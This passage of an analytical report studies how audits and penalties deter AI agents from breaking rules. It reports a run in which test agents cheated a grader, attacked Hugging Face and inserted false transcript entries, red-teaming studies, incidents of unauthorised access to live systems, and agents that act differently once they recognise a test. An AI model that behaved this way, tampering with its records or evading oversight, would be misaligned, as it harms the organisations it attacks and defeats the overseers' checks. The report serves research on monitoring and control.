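The whistleblowers did more than refuse to cheat. One, prover-beta, warned others privately, filed formal reports and stopped working until the organisers fixed the problem. Another, prover-rho, tested the weakness for itself and exposed it on the public board. Others demanded that the organisers remove the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed stronger checks, as did some of the agents that had cheated.

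None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the feedback channel during the run, and the agents had no power to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone. Witnesses raise the detection probability only if someone acts on their reports. Here 24 of them identified real violations, but cheating agents still faced no penalty. The warnings also came after the checker had accepted the cheats, and in Vaid's experiments warnings given that late were much less effective.

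The Indian Express reports that the DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions, shared rules and communication channels that people can monitor for groups of agents. They argue that cutting off legitimate channels would push agents to create hidden ones. The experiment gives good reason to monitor complaints, but it didn't test any of these remedies.

It was also a single run with no comparison group. All the cheating followed from one agent's discovery, so the 100 agents are not 100 independent observations. In another run, the agents might never have found the weakness, or it might have spread to many more of them before the problems ran out. The 14% cheating rate is therefore weak evidence of how often such agents would cheat in general. One whistleblower also suspected that the exercise was a test of its alignment, and it might have behaved differently if it hadn't.

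### How well the deterrence condition fits

These experiments, like the earlier arguments about preferences and training, support the direction of the deterrence condition more than its threshold. Agents cheated less after news of an audit and a penalty, colluded less under escalating fines, and reported honestly when the stated payoffs favoured honesty. But the trader in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment rarely got a bad trade approved even when the condition predicted misreporting, and a third of the agents in Vaid's reviewer experiment copied cheats even though they had little reason to expect to gain from them.

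These results would be consistent if only some agents, or some models, weigh gains against penalties in a given situation. Suppose that 60% of the agents in the review example would never file a false report, 10% would copy any method they saw, and 30% would weigh the gain against the penalty. If the agents could see a false report that others had filed, raising the audit rate past 12.5% would cut violations from 40% to 10%. The threshold would still exist, but a company that looked only at the total would find some agents honest without audits and others dishonest despite them. Because audits would deter only the agents that weigh penalties, the company would also need to remove false reports from the shared record to stop others from copying them.

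A direct test would hold the task, the gain and the penalty fixed and tell different groups of agents that the audit rate is 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. With the payoffs from the review example, agents that calculate their expected payoff should deviate at 10% and comply at 15%. If agents respond only to the mention of an audit, all four groups should behave alike. A steady decline in deviation as the audit rate rises would suggest that agents notice the rate but don't calculate precisely, or that they value the gain and the penalty differently.

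About 90 agents per group would usually be enough to detect a fall in violations from 50% to 30%. Vaid's typical groups of 84 are close to that size. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 agents per group. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on several models and run longer trials in which agents learn the audit rate from experience. Single-round tests can't capture collusion that develops over long interactions, which Shi, Zhang and Yang study in another 2026 paper that Vaid cites.

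## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and a model fitted to it

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found an unauthorised way to communicate, and more than half of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had set up the situation to study deviation. Most of the attackers were trying to get past a check on their work that OpenAI was not running.

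### What the agents did

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, produced it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after three researchers spent six days at OpenAI.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. In each task, the agent is told of a flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI told the agents not to use any other method. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the named flaw, so many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly.

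OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of runs, many lasting days, and meant to keep them separate. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On July 8, one agent turned part of the store into a message board. By July 13, agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They expected the grader to reject these flags, because the ExploitGym paper describes a second AI model that judges whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader left that check out, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, an October 2026 preprint by P. Jameson Graber, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents "did all of this for no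 improvement on evaluation score."

Hundreds of agents looked for a way to make their answers look legitimate. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs that would reveal how the grader worked. After one agent found a serious weakness in the company's systems early on July 11, most of the agents on the board joined the attack within a day. The investigators classified the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. They found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted a solution or records of other attempts, and 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent.

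METR estimates that there were about 700 attackers. Its published timeline gives a starting time for 684 of 1,206 agents, or 57%. The attack subsided after a large share of the runs ended at the same time early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19.

### Signs of calculation

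Much of this fits the definition of strategic deviation. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined because they thought it would help. Their belief about the grader was false, but they acted on it.

Some agents weighed risks explicitly. One had prepared to interfere with the grading process but dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of ruining its task. Other agents looked for agents near the end of their runs and tried to recruit them for risky experiments. One recruiter argued that its target had already seen a flag it shouldn't have and so had no score left to lose. In the deterrence condition, F is zero for such an agent.

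Other behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a higher score. Several agents volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own tasks and would benefit only others. METR reports that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. An operator who used each agent's own score to estimate the gain, g, would have underestimated it.

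This evidence has its own limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception, and they found that their AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which is an example of witnesses sharing a blind spot. The broad sequence of events is well supported, but the counts of motives are less certain.

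### Why a believed audit can cause an attack

Graber models the decision to attack as a *mean-field game*, in which the population is so large that each agent responds to what the whole group is doing rather than to particular individuals. The agents differ only in how much time they have left.

An agent that has read the message board already has the correct flag, but its transcript shows how it got the flag. The agent scores 0 if the grader checks the transcript for this and 1 otherwise. If the agent believes that the grader checks with probability b, its expected score is 1 − b.

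That belief affects agents differently depending on their tasks. Suppose b is 80%. An agent that could solve its task honestly would score 1 by ignoring the board and 0.2 on average after reading it. An agent with an impossible task would score 0 by ignoring the board and 0.2 on average after reading it. The expected audit therefore gives only the first agent a reason to avoid the board. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no model had ever solved.

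Once an agent has the flag, it can wait or attack. Three quantities determine which is better:

- The *individual reach* is the rate at which an attacker finds a way to fix its own transcript.
- The *collective reach* reflects the chance that an attacker helps to find a method that works for everyone. Agents that wait would benefit from such a method too, so this is a reason to attack only for agents that care about the others. It rises with the number of agents on the board.
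- The *perceived hazard* is the rate at which an attacker expects someone to shut it down, leaving it with a score of 0.

Fixing the transcript raises the agent's expected score from 1 − b to 1, a gain of b. Being shut down costs it 1 − b. Over a short period, attacking is therefore worth

b × (individual reach + collective reach) − (1 − b) × hazard

and setting this to zero gives the threshold belief:

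threshold = hazard / (hazard + individual reach + collective reach)

Suppose the hazard is 1 and each kind of reach is 0.5. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance of a check gains 0.2 per unit of time by attacking (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1), while one that thinks the chance is 40% loses 0.2. Graber proves that no agent attacks in equilibrium if the shared belief is no higher than the threshold calculated with the largest number of agents on the board at any one time.

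With the same numbers, every agent eventually attacks if the shared belief is above two-thirds (1/1.5), because each agent's individual reach is then enough reason to attack. If the belief is between 50% and two-thirds, some agents may attack while others don't.

A more credible audit makes a violation less attractive in the deterrence condition, but here it makes an attack more attractive, because the attack is a second violation that protects the agent from being caught for the first. If agents were sure that nobody would check how they got the flag, they would have no reason to tamper with the evidence. Gans and Holden's model has a related effect, in which more frequent audits lead some agents to put more effort into concealment.

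### Three ways to prevent it

Under the formula, a designer has three options. One is to announce that nobody checks how agents get their answers. If agents believe this, b falls to zero and none of them attacks, whatever the hazard or the reach. But they can then cheat freely, so the evaluation no longer measures whether they can do the task.

The second option is to seal the transcripts so that neither one agent nor a group can alter them. Both kinds of reach are then zero, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 0 + 0) = 1. No agent attacks at any belief below certainty if it thinks attacking carries some risk. Graber prefers this option because the audit stays credible.

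Partial protection helps too. If the designer halves both kinds of reach in the worked example, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

The third option is to raise the perceived hazard, for example by planting false credentials that trigger an alarm when an agent uses them. To prevent an attack, the hazard must be at least

b × (individual reach + collective reach) / (1 − b)

With a total reach of 1, that is 1.5 for agents that put the chance of a check at 60%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Tampering therefore has to look more dangerous as the audit becomes more convincing. Agents may also lower their estimate of the hazard when they see others attack without consequences, as happened for days in July.

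A company might instead try to prevent a repeat by making its grader match the published description. In the model, this would not stop the attack, because agents act on their beliefs about the grader, and they already believed it was strict. It could even make things worse, because if the grader really checked transcripts, successful tampering would have a real effect.

Gans and Holden's idea of crediting honest reports that a task is impossible could help earlier, because it would give agents with impossible tasks something to lose. In the worked example, an attacker with plenty of time has a one-in-three chance of fixing its own transcript before it is shut down (0.5/1.5). If agents think a check is 80% likely, submitting the flag without tampering is worth 0.2. An agent that cares only about its own score would therefore prefer an honest report to either option if the credit were just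 over a third.

### What a sealed record has to do

Graber acknowledges that the result about sealed transcripts is nearly true by definition. In the model, the only benefit of an attack is a better-looking transcript, so an attack has no benefit if transcripts can't change. The real agents also wanted information. Even with a sealed transcript, an agent might attack to learn whether the grader was strict before deciding what to submit. The July data can't show how many of the 97 information-seekers would have refrained from attacking if the transcripts had been sealed.

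Agents also have to know that the record is sealed. According to METR, several agents realised that a grader probably wouldn't use the logs they could edit. They were right, but some deleted entries anyway in case it helped. The model allows for this because an agent is indifferent between tampering and doing nothing when the reach and the hazard are both zero. A company that seals its records should therefore also make it risky to try to alter them.

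Sealing a transcript would preserve any entries that were false when written. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite its earlier history by July 13, but at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained new entries that misrepresented what the agent had done. In one test, the transcript showed a harmless command that the agent had never run.

The investigators found only false entries that were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. So the number of successful falsifications understates how many agents might falsify their transcripts if they had a reliable method.

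This is a reason to collect evidence outside the environment that the agent controls. For example, a separate system could record the commands that reach the target program, and a reviewer could compare them with the agent's transcript. Huang and colleagues, whose experiments with research agents Graber cites, similarly recommend keeping performance measures out of the agent's control and recalculating results independently. They base this on measured behaviour and don't test the model.

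### How well the model fits

The published timeline shows when each of the 1,206 agents first read the board, when it joined the attack and when its run ended. Graber fed the arrivals and departures into the model and adjusted five numbers, including the belief and the hazard, to see whether the model would reproduce the attack. The table compares the best fit of the first version with the data. All times are in UTC.

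| Feature | What happened | First model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% |
| Share attacking from the afternoon of July 9 to the evening of July 10 | About 22% throughout | No steady level |
| When half of the agents on the board were attacking | About 9:30 on July 11 | About 9:30 on July 11 |
| Share attacking late on July 11 | 92% | 71% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 |
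| Median hours left on arrival, attackers and others | 26 and 7 | 18 and 14 |

The first model roughly matched the size of the attack and the hour of the surge, but little else. None of the 3,454 parameter settings where the calculation converged produced the long plateau, in which a minority attacked and everyone else held back. Agents that share one belief and see the same events have little reason to split into a stable minority and majority, so they join the attack almost all at once when conditions change.

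The model also mispredicted which later arrivals would attack. In the model, an attacker faces the hazard for the rest of its run, so late arrivals with a lot of time left tend not to attack. In reality, those agents were more likely to attack than late arrivals with little time left.

The model also fit the data less closely than an S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers and no theory of why agents attack. Graber measured the typical gap between the predicted and actual share of agents that had joined by each hour, which was 5.4 percentage points for the model and 4.3 for the curve. A good match on the hour of the surge is therefore weak evidence for the model.

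Graber then changed the model in stages. The last column of the next table gives the smallest gap for each version, which sometimes occurred at different settings from those that matched the listed features.

| Version | Features matched together | Features missed | Smallest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Size, hour of surge | The other four | 5.4 |
| Attackers make one discovery that helps them | No reliable improvement | The same four | 5.3 |
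| Six discoveries, at the times they really happened | Size, hour of surge, late level, who attacked | Plateau, busiest hour | 6.5 |
| The same, but news spreads slowly | All but the plateau | Plateau | 5.7 |
| The same six discoveries, but agents hold different beliefs | All but the late level | Late level | 2.0 |
| Different beliefs, and agents can't foresee the discoveries | All but the late level | Late level | About 2 |

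Unlike the versions in the first two rows, those in the last four take the times of the discoveries from the data, and these times largely determine when the surge happens. Their scores therefore measure how well the model describes agents' responses to the discoveries, not whether it could have predicted the attack.

The second version assumes that attackers find new methods by working on them, so more attackers mean faster progress. It failed because the discovery that was supposed to cause the surge typically arrived 11 hours after it. Adding more such discoveries didn't solve the problem, because agents that expected progress did better by waiting for others to take the risk. The surge still came before the discoveries had made much difference.

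Giving agents different beliefs improved the model most. In the last version, each of the six discoveries doubles an attacker's individual reach, and the collective reach is zero. At the settings that match five features, an attack before the first discovery is worthwhile only for an agent that is more than 91% sure of a check. This threshold falls to 56% after the third discovery and 14% after the sixth. Agents above 91% attack from the start and form the plateau. Those below 14% never attack. The rest join in groups as the discoveries arrive, which spreads the surge over several hours.

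This version still has too many holdouts. Late on July 11, it has 83% of the agents on the board attacking, compared with 92% in reality. At one point that evening, 565 agents were on the board and 48 were not attacking, including 9 that had attacked and then stopped, which the model does not allow.

These versions depend mostly on the agents' beliefs about whether they would be checked, which nobody has measured. Graber chose a standard bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale for these beliefs and adjusted its centre and spread to fit the attack. In the version's first test, only 21 of 1,296 settings beat the S-shaped curve. The fitted distribution implies that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain they would be checked and between a tenth and a fifth hardly believed they would be. Someone with access to the transcripts could look for evidence of those beliefs.

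### The few agents that made the discoveries

The model treats the discoveries as external events because a small group made them. About a dozen agents produced the main breakthroughs and directed others. Around a hundred repeated the discoveries and turned them into methods that others could use, and some 700 took part in the attack. Only this last group resembles the population of interchangeable agents in a mean-field game.

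While it was active, one coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. The investigators identified 11 agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All 11 had stopped running by early July 12, when activity fell sharply. Many other agents stopped at the same time, so the fall does not prove that the attack depended on the coordinators.

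If it did, an audit rate that deters the typical agent may not be enough. Deterring a coordinator could prevent a discovery that would make deviation worthwhile for hundreds of other agents. A company might therefore audit coordinators more often than other agents, or limit how many others an agent can direct. However, if a coordinator cares about the hundreds of agents its discovery would benefit, it may gain more from deviating and so need a stronger deterrent.

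Graber also concludes that measures aimed at the agents' beliefs have to be in place before an attack starts. In a version of the model where attackers make the discoveries, the prospect of a discovery cannot start an attack, because nobody searches until someone attacks. In principle, it can keep an existing attack going at beliefs too low to have started one. This result is about the model's equations. When Graber calculated more precisely, the settings at which the model had seemed to reproduce the July attack either disappeared or no longer matched it.

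### Copying or calculating

Agents might also have joined because they saw others joining. The surge looks like a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to withdraw. In the first version of the model, however, more attackers mostly give the other agents a reason to wait, because they raise the chance of a shared method. The last version fits most of the data without any interaction between agents, but this doesn't rule out copying.

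Cheats spread between agents in Vaid's experiments and in the Google DeepMind run. In the July incident, agents learned of each discovery from the same board that showed them what others were doing. A model fitted to the times when agents joined can't easily separate the effect of learning about a discovery from the effect of seeing what others were doing.

Graber proposes a test for one kind of influence. Among agents that arrived at the same hour with the same amount of time left, it compares those that had received an assignment traceable to a coordinator with those that had not. If the first group attacked earlier or more often, individual relationships mattered and the agents were not interchangeable. The published timeline doesn't record assignments, so OpenAI or METR would have to release that information.

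So far, the model comes from one single-author preprint and has been fitted to one incident. Graber made substantial use of language models to program the calculations, search the literature and draft the paper, and has published the code so that others can repeat the analysis. Repeating it would check the calculations, but testing whether the same pattern of beliefs and discoveries explains other attacks would require data from another incident.

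## Simulation before deployment compared with red-teaming

Graber could fit his model only after about 700 agents had attacked a real company. A company that wants a forecast before releasing its own agents can simulate the agent population or red-team the real system.

### What each method takes as given

Suppose the software company simulates its 1,000 review agents. The programmer gives each simulated agent two possible moves, which are to do the review or to skip it and report a pass. The programmer also sets the gain, the penalty, the detection probability and a rule for how agents learn. The program can then try thousands of audit rates and penalties in an afternoon, as Shi and colleagues did for their image market. It can also follow a large population for hundreds of rounds and find a tipping point that a test with a dozen agents would miss.

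But simulated agents can't do anything the programmer left out. Suppose real agents can also choose to run only the tests that are sure to pass. An audit that reruns the same tests will confirm the report, so d is zero for this move and agents gain from it at any audit rate. The simulation would still show every agent complying at an audit rate of 13%, and trying more settings wouldn't help, because the move is missing from all of them. The July attack began when agents turned a software store into a message board, which a modeller is unlikely to have listed in advance.

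Red-teamers work on the real system with real agents, so they don't have to list the agents' possible moves or guess whether an audit would catch them. But every attempt takes time and computing, so a red team usually covers only a few configurations and agents. If attackers succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, the company still doesn't know how many of its 1,000 agents would break a rule during ordinary work.

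### Redesigning a system against its strongest attacks

In *MaMa*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) use red-teaming to design a multi-agent system as well as test it. They treat the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds, much as agents respond to a published audit rate. The leader is a language model that decides which agents the system has, which tools each can use, and which agents can message each other. The follower is a second model that picks one agent, replaces its instructions with malicious ones, and tries to do as much harm as possible.

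The attacker makes 25 attempts on each design and learns from its five best so far. Judge models rate the safety of each attempt from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. They also rate the quality of the system's work when nobody is attacking it. The designer sees the five strongest attacks and revises the design. After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns the design with the best combined score.

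The starting designs already had two common safeguards that restrict agents' access to tools. The table gives average safety over the five least safe runs:

| Task | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, attacked | Final design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

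Many of the final designs require at least three agents for a risky action: one to request it, one to draft it and one to approve it. These designs also held up fairly well against attacks that the designer hadn't seen. An attacker assigned a particular harmful action succeeded 17% of the time in travel planning, compared with 56% against the standard safeguards. In code generation, the figures were 25% and 47%.

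Nöther and colleagues prepared systems for several corrupt agents at once by letting the attacker control three agents during the design phase. This lowered the quality of the personal assistant's work from 3.4 to 1.5. They conclude that this kind of preparation makes systems safer, but their figures are mixed, with safety in code generation falling from 4.6 to 4.0.

The "strongest" attack is only the strongest that Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, found in 25 attempts. The corrupted agent is also instructed to do harm, so the method measures how much damage a deviating agent can do, not whether an agent would choose to deviate. If an agent can achieve little by deviating alone, it gains less from doing so, and the company can deter it with fewer audits.

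Three-agent approval is less effective against agents that deviate together, as copies of one model may. Most of the final designs stayed safe with up to three corrupted agents, but safety fell steeply with more than three.

### Attackers that only want profit

A strategic deviator pursues its own gain, and harm to others is incidental. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) builds an attacker with that objective. A program rewrites the attacker's instructions in several ways, plays each version against the same target agent, keeps the versions that earn the most, and repeats. Nobody tells the attacker what an attack looks like, and no judge reads the transcripts.

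In one of their four games, two agents negotiate how to split 100. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 to share, and either agent can walk away with nothing. The attacker was GPT-5.2, and the researchers played 20 games against each target before the search and 20 after it:

| Target | Attacker's average profit before the search | Attacker's average profit after it | Target's average profit after it |
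|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

All six targets lost money on average, although they could have walked away without a loss. The figures for GPT-5.2 imply that it made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 per deal. The attackers mostly succeeded by misstating the rules or pressing for a quick decision, and a filter that looks for typical security attacks might have missed many of these messages.

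This kind of search measures how much an agent can gain by deviating, which most studies of audit rates assume. Here the best strategy found was worth 19 to 45 more than ordinary bargaining. An ordinary agent would probably gain less, because it can't practise repeatedly against the same opponent. The games had no audits or penalties, but a company could add its own, and the search would then look for the move that earns the most after expected penalties.

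Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to improve the targets. They showed each target its worst games, had it summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the list to its instructions. The targets' average profits rose to between 1.6 and 9.3. They would have earned 18 to 20 against the original attacker if every game had ended in a deal, so the new rules may have made them refuse good offers too.

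The improved targets also faced the same attackers as before, which is an easy test. In preliminary results against newly trained attackers, most targets held up, but some needed further rounds.

### An auditor that learns where to look

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) train a small language model as an auditor that poses as a customer to find rule violations. Its target is a larger model that books flights with eight tools and must follow 20 rules, such as quoting prices in dollars and asking for confirmation before booking. The auditor sees only the conversation, but a separate program checks the whole record, including tool calls, and turns the result into a reward.

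The auditor earns full credit for the first violation of a rule, half for the second and nothing after that, so it has a reason to look for new kinds. It loses credit for messages that no real customer would write. The table shows how many of the 20 rules each tester caught the target breaking, over 50 new scenarios:

| Tester | Rules broken at least once |
|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 1 |
| Fixed script | 1 |
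| Untrained model with 30 billion parameters | 7 |
| Trained model with 4 billion parameters | 11 or 12 |
| Cooperative simulated customer with 30 billion parameters | 12 |

Training the auditor clearly worked better than using a larger model, but a simulated customer that only tried to complete its bookings did at least as well as the trained auditor. It got further into the booking process, where the target broke a rule about disclosing fares. In one evaluation of a trained auditor, the target made 461 searches and only three bookings. The lack of recorded violations for eight or nine rules therefore doesn't show that the target follows them, because many of them apply only at the booking stage.

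The count for the trained auditor is 11 or 12 because of a scoring problem. A language model judged four of the rules during training, and Mishra and colleagues later found that it agreed with human reviewers in only 40% of 208 cases. In effect, the company was rewarding flags without checking the evidence, and one version of the auditor learned to exploit this. The number of confirmation-rule violations that the judge credited to it rose from 133 to 302 between checkpoints, but a fixed rule confirmed none of them.

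The number of violations was also a poor guide to their variety. One auditor produced 1,914 violations per 100 conversations across 11 rules, while another produced 1,176 across 12. Many were probably mistakes by the target rather than strategic deviations, since it had little to gain by failing to suggest a round trip.

### How many runs a rare deviation takes

To estimate how often agents deviate in ordinary work, a company has to watch ordinary work, and rare deviations take a great many runs. If each run has the same chance, v, of containing a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n runs is

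1 − (1 − v)^n

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of showing an incident. One incident involved four runs, so six runs were affected in all, and the chance of seeing an affected run would be about 4%. A company would need around 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an incident, or 70,000 for the same chance of seeing an affected run.

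A clean test is therefore weak reassurance. If n runs show no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs that is 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 violations in a million actions. Observing a few incidents doesn't give a precise rate either. With three in 141,006 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

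Reviewers also miss incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security, and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower than the original figure. The rates differ because they are based on different kinds of run. A company would want a rate based on runs under conditions like its own, but these reviews don't include the number of such runs.

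The conditions in Anthropic's incidents were unusual. The models were told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. They also ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to released products. A company with different tasks and controls can't assume that either rate applies to it.

It is also unclear how far these were strategic deviations. Anthropic first attributed the behaviour mainly to false beliefs, because the models often described the real internet as a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing the task.

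Replays of one run suggest that a clearer rule would have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of samples, and in 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. The figure fell to 23% when they added a notice prohibiting access, and to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited it. Another model, Mythos 5, was harder to stop in replays of a different incident. It stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

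### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, saw a much higher rate. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

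The true rate would probably be between 4% and 15% if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and other material on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the 122 runs provide less information than 122 separate trials would.

AISI's set-up also differed from Anthropic's. AISI had opened internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, and had switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. The gap between 8% and a few in 100,000 therefore can't show which company's models are safer, or even that the same model behaved differently in the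 two set-ups.

A more efficient way to measure a rare deviation is to work out when it happens and test those conditions directly. Suppose one task in 10,000 is impossible and agents cheat on 30% of impossible tasks. A test of 1,000 ordinary tasks would have about a 3% chance of catching any cheating, but a test of 20 impossible tasks would almost certainly catch some. The company can then estimate the overall rate of cheating by multiplying the 30% by the share of impossible tasks in its logs.

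Anthropic did the first half of this by building simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of cases, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the AI model running the exercise was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. Without knowing that frequency, nobody can use the 82% to predict how often Mythos 5 would take severely harmful actions in real use.

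### Agents that recognise a test

In all the harmful runs that Anthropic reviewed from these exercises, the model treated the scenario as at least partly fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The scenario was in fact simulated, so it is hard to say what the same models would do when the stakes were real.

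An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test creates an error in the opposite direction. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, but deviates 20% of the time when it thinks the work is real. The tests will show a deviation rate of 2%, but the rate after release will be 20%. Simulation is as vulnerable to this problem as red-teaming, because a modeller who bases the simulated agents' behaviour on test results will use the 2% rate.

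Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, propose making tests and real work indistinguishable. In their model, a company can't punish an agent, only decide whether to release it. An aligned agent always wants to behave well. A misaligned agent gains R by behaving badly after release, loses 1 by behaving well after release, and gets nothing if the company doesn't release it. If a misaligned agent can recognise a test, it behaves well until release and badly afterwards, so the company can't use the tests to tell it from an aligned agent.

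Now suppose the company erases the agent's memory between tests and makes each one look exactly like the real task. The agent can't tell where it is, so it has to behave well with the same probability, y, every time. If the company runs N tests and releases only agents that pass them all, the misaligned agent can expect

y^N × [(1 − y) × R − y]

The first part is the chance of passing every test, and the part in brackets is what release is then worth to the agent. This is largest when

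y = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1)

For an agent with R = 4, that gives:

| Tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of being released and then behaving badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 22% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 72% | 5.2% | 1.5% |

More tests therefore filter out most misaligned agents, and the few that pass behave better after release than they would have without tests.

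Chen and colleagues show that the company may even want to release an agent it knows is misaligned. In the example, uncertainty can make the agent behave well up to 80% of the time. If good behaviour helps the company as much as bad behaviour harms it, releasing the agent is worthwhile. If bad behaviour does ten times as much harm, the company needs good behaviour at least 91% of the time and should concentrate on filtering. Filtering works even if the company can't commit to a release policy in advance, but getting as much good behaviour as possible from a misaligned agent requires commitment.

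A company that can't erase the agent's memory can instead randomize the number of tests, but this works only if the company commits to doing so. To keep the agent unsure whether it is being tested, the company must sometimes release it blindly, which it would prefer not to do when the time comes. If the agent gets only imperfect clues about whether it is being tested, a company that commits to its policy can still filter out almost all misaligned agents by running enough tests.

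Erasing a software agent's memory is easy, but making a test look real is hard. A language model writes the messages from simulated people in Anthropic's exercises, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way. A company could build tests from copies of real tasks, with the real tools and records. This works for reviewing software but less well for payments or messages to customers, because a convincing test of those needs someone or something to respond.

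Making real work look like a test is also risky. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a misaligned agent gains nothing from behaving badly in a test, so it holds back when it cannot tell whether a task is one. But the models in Anthropic's exercises behaved harmfully while describing the scene as fake. An agent like that might do more harm if its operator told it that any task could be a test. Making tests more realistic seems safer.

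### Running real agents and solving the game

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* combines simulation and red-teaming. Researchers measure payoffs by running real agents, calculate the equilibrium, search for a move that does better, add it to the list of possible moves and repeat.

In the review case, the company might start with two options, honest reviews and false reports. It measures the payoff of each at an audit rate of 13% and finds that a false report loses 0.4 on average, so the equilibrium is for everyone to be honest. Then it gives an attacking agent the full rules and tells it to earn as much credit as it can. The attacker finds a third option, which is to run only the easy tests. This saves less work than skipping the review, so the gain is 6 instead of 10, but an audit exposes it only 20% of the time. Running only the easy tests therefore gains 3.5 on average (0.974 × 6 − 0.026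 × 90).

The company adds the move to the game and solves it again. Now every agent runs only the easy tests. The company then has auditors choose the tests, which raises the probability of detecting this move to 70%. The move now loses 2.7 on average, and the search for a better one starts again.

Measured payoffs vary widely because a false report usually gains 10 and occasionally loses 90. With 200 runs, the company could estimate the average payoff only to within about 4, which is too imprecise to distinguish a loss of 0.4 from a gain. It would do better to audit 200 planted false reports, estimate the detection probability, and calculate the average from that. This narrows the margin to about 0.7, if the company already knows the gain and the penalty.

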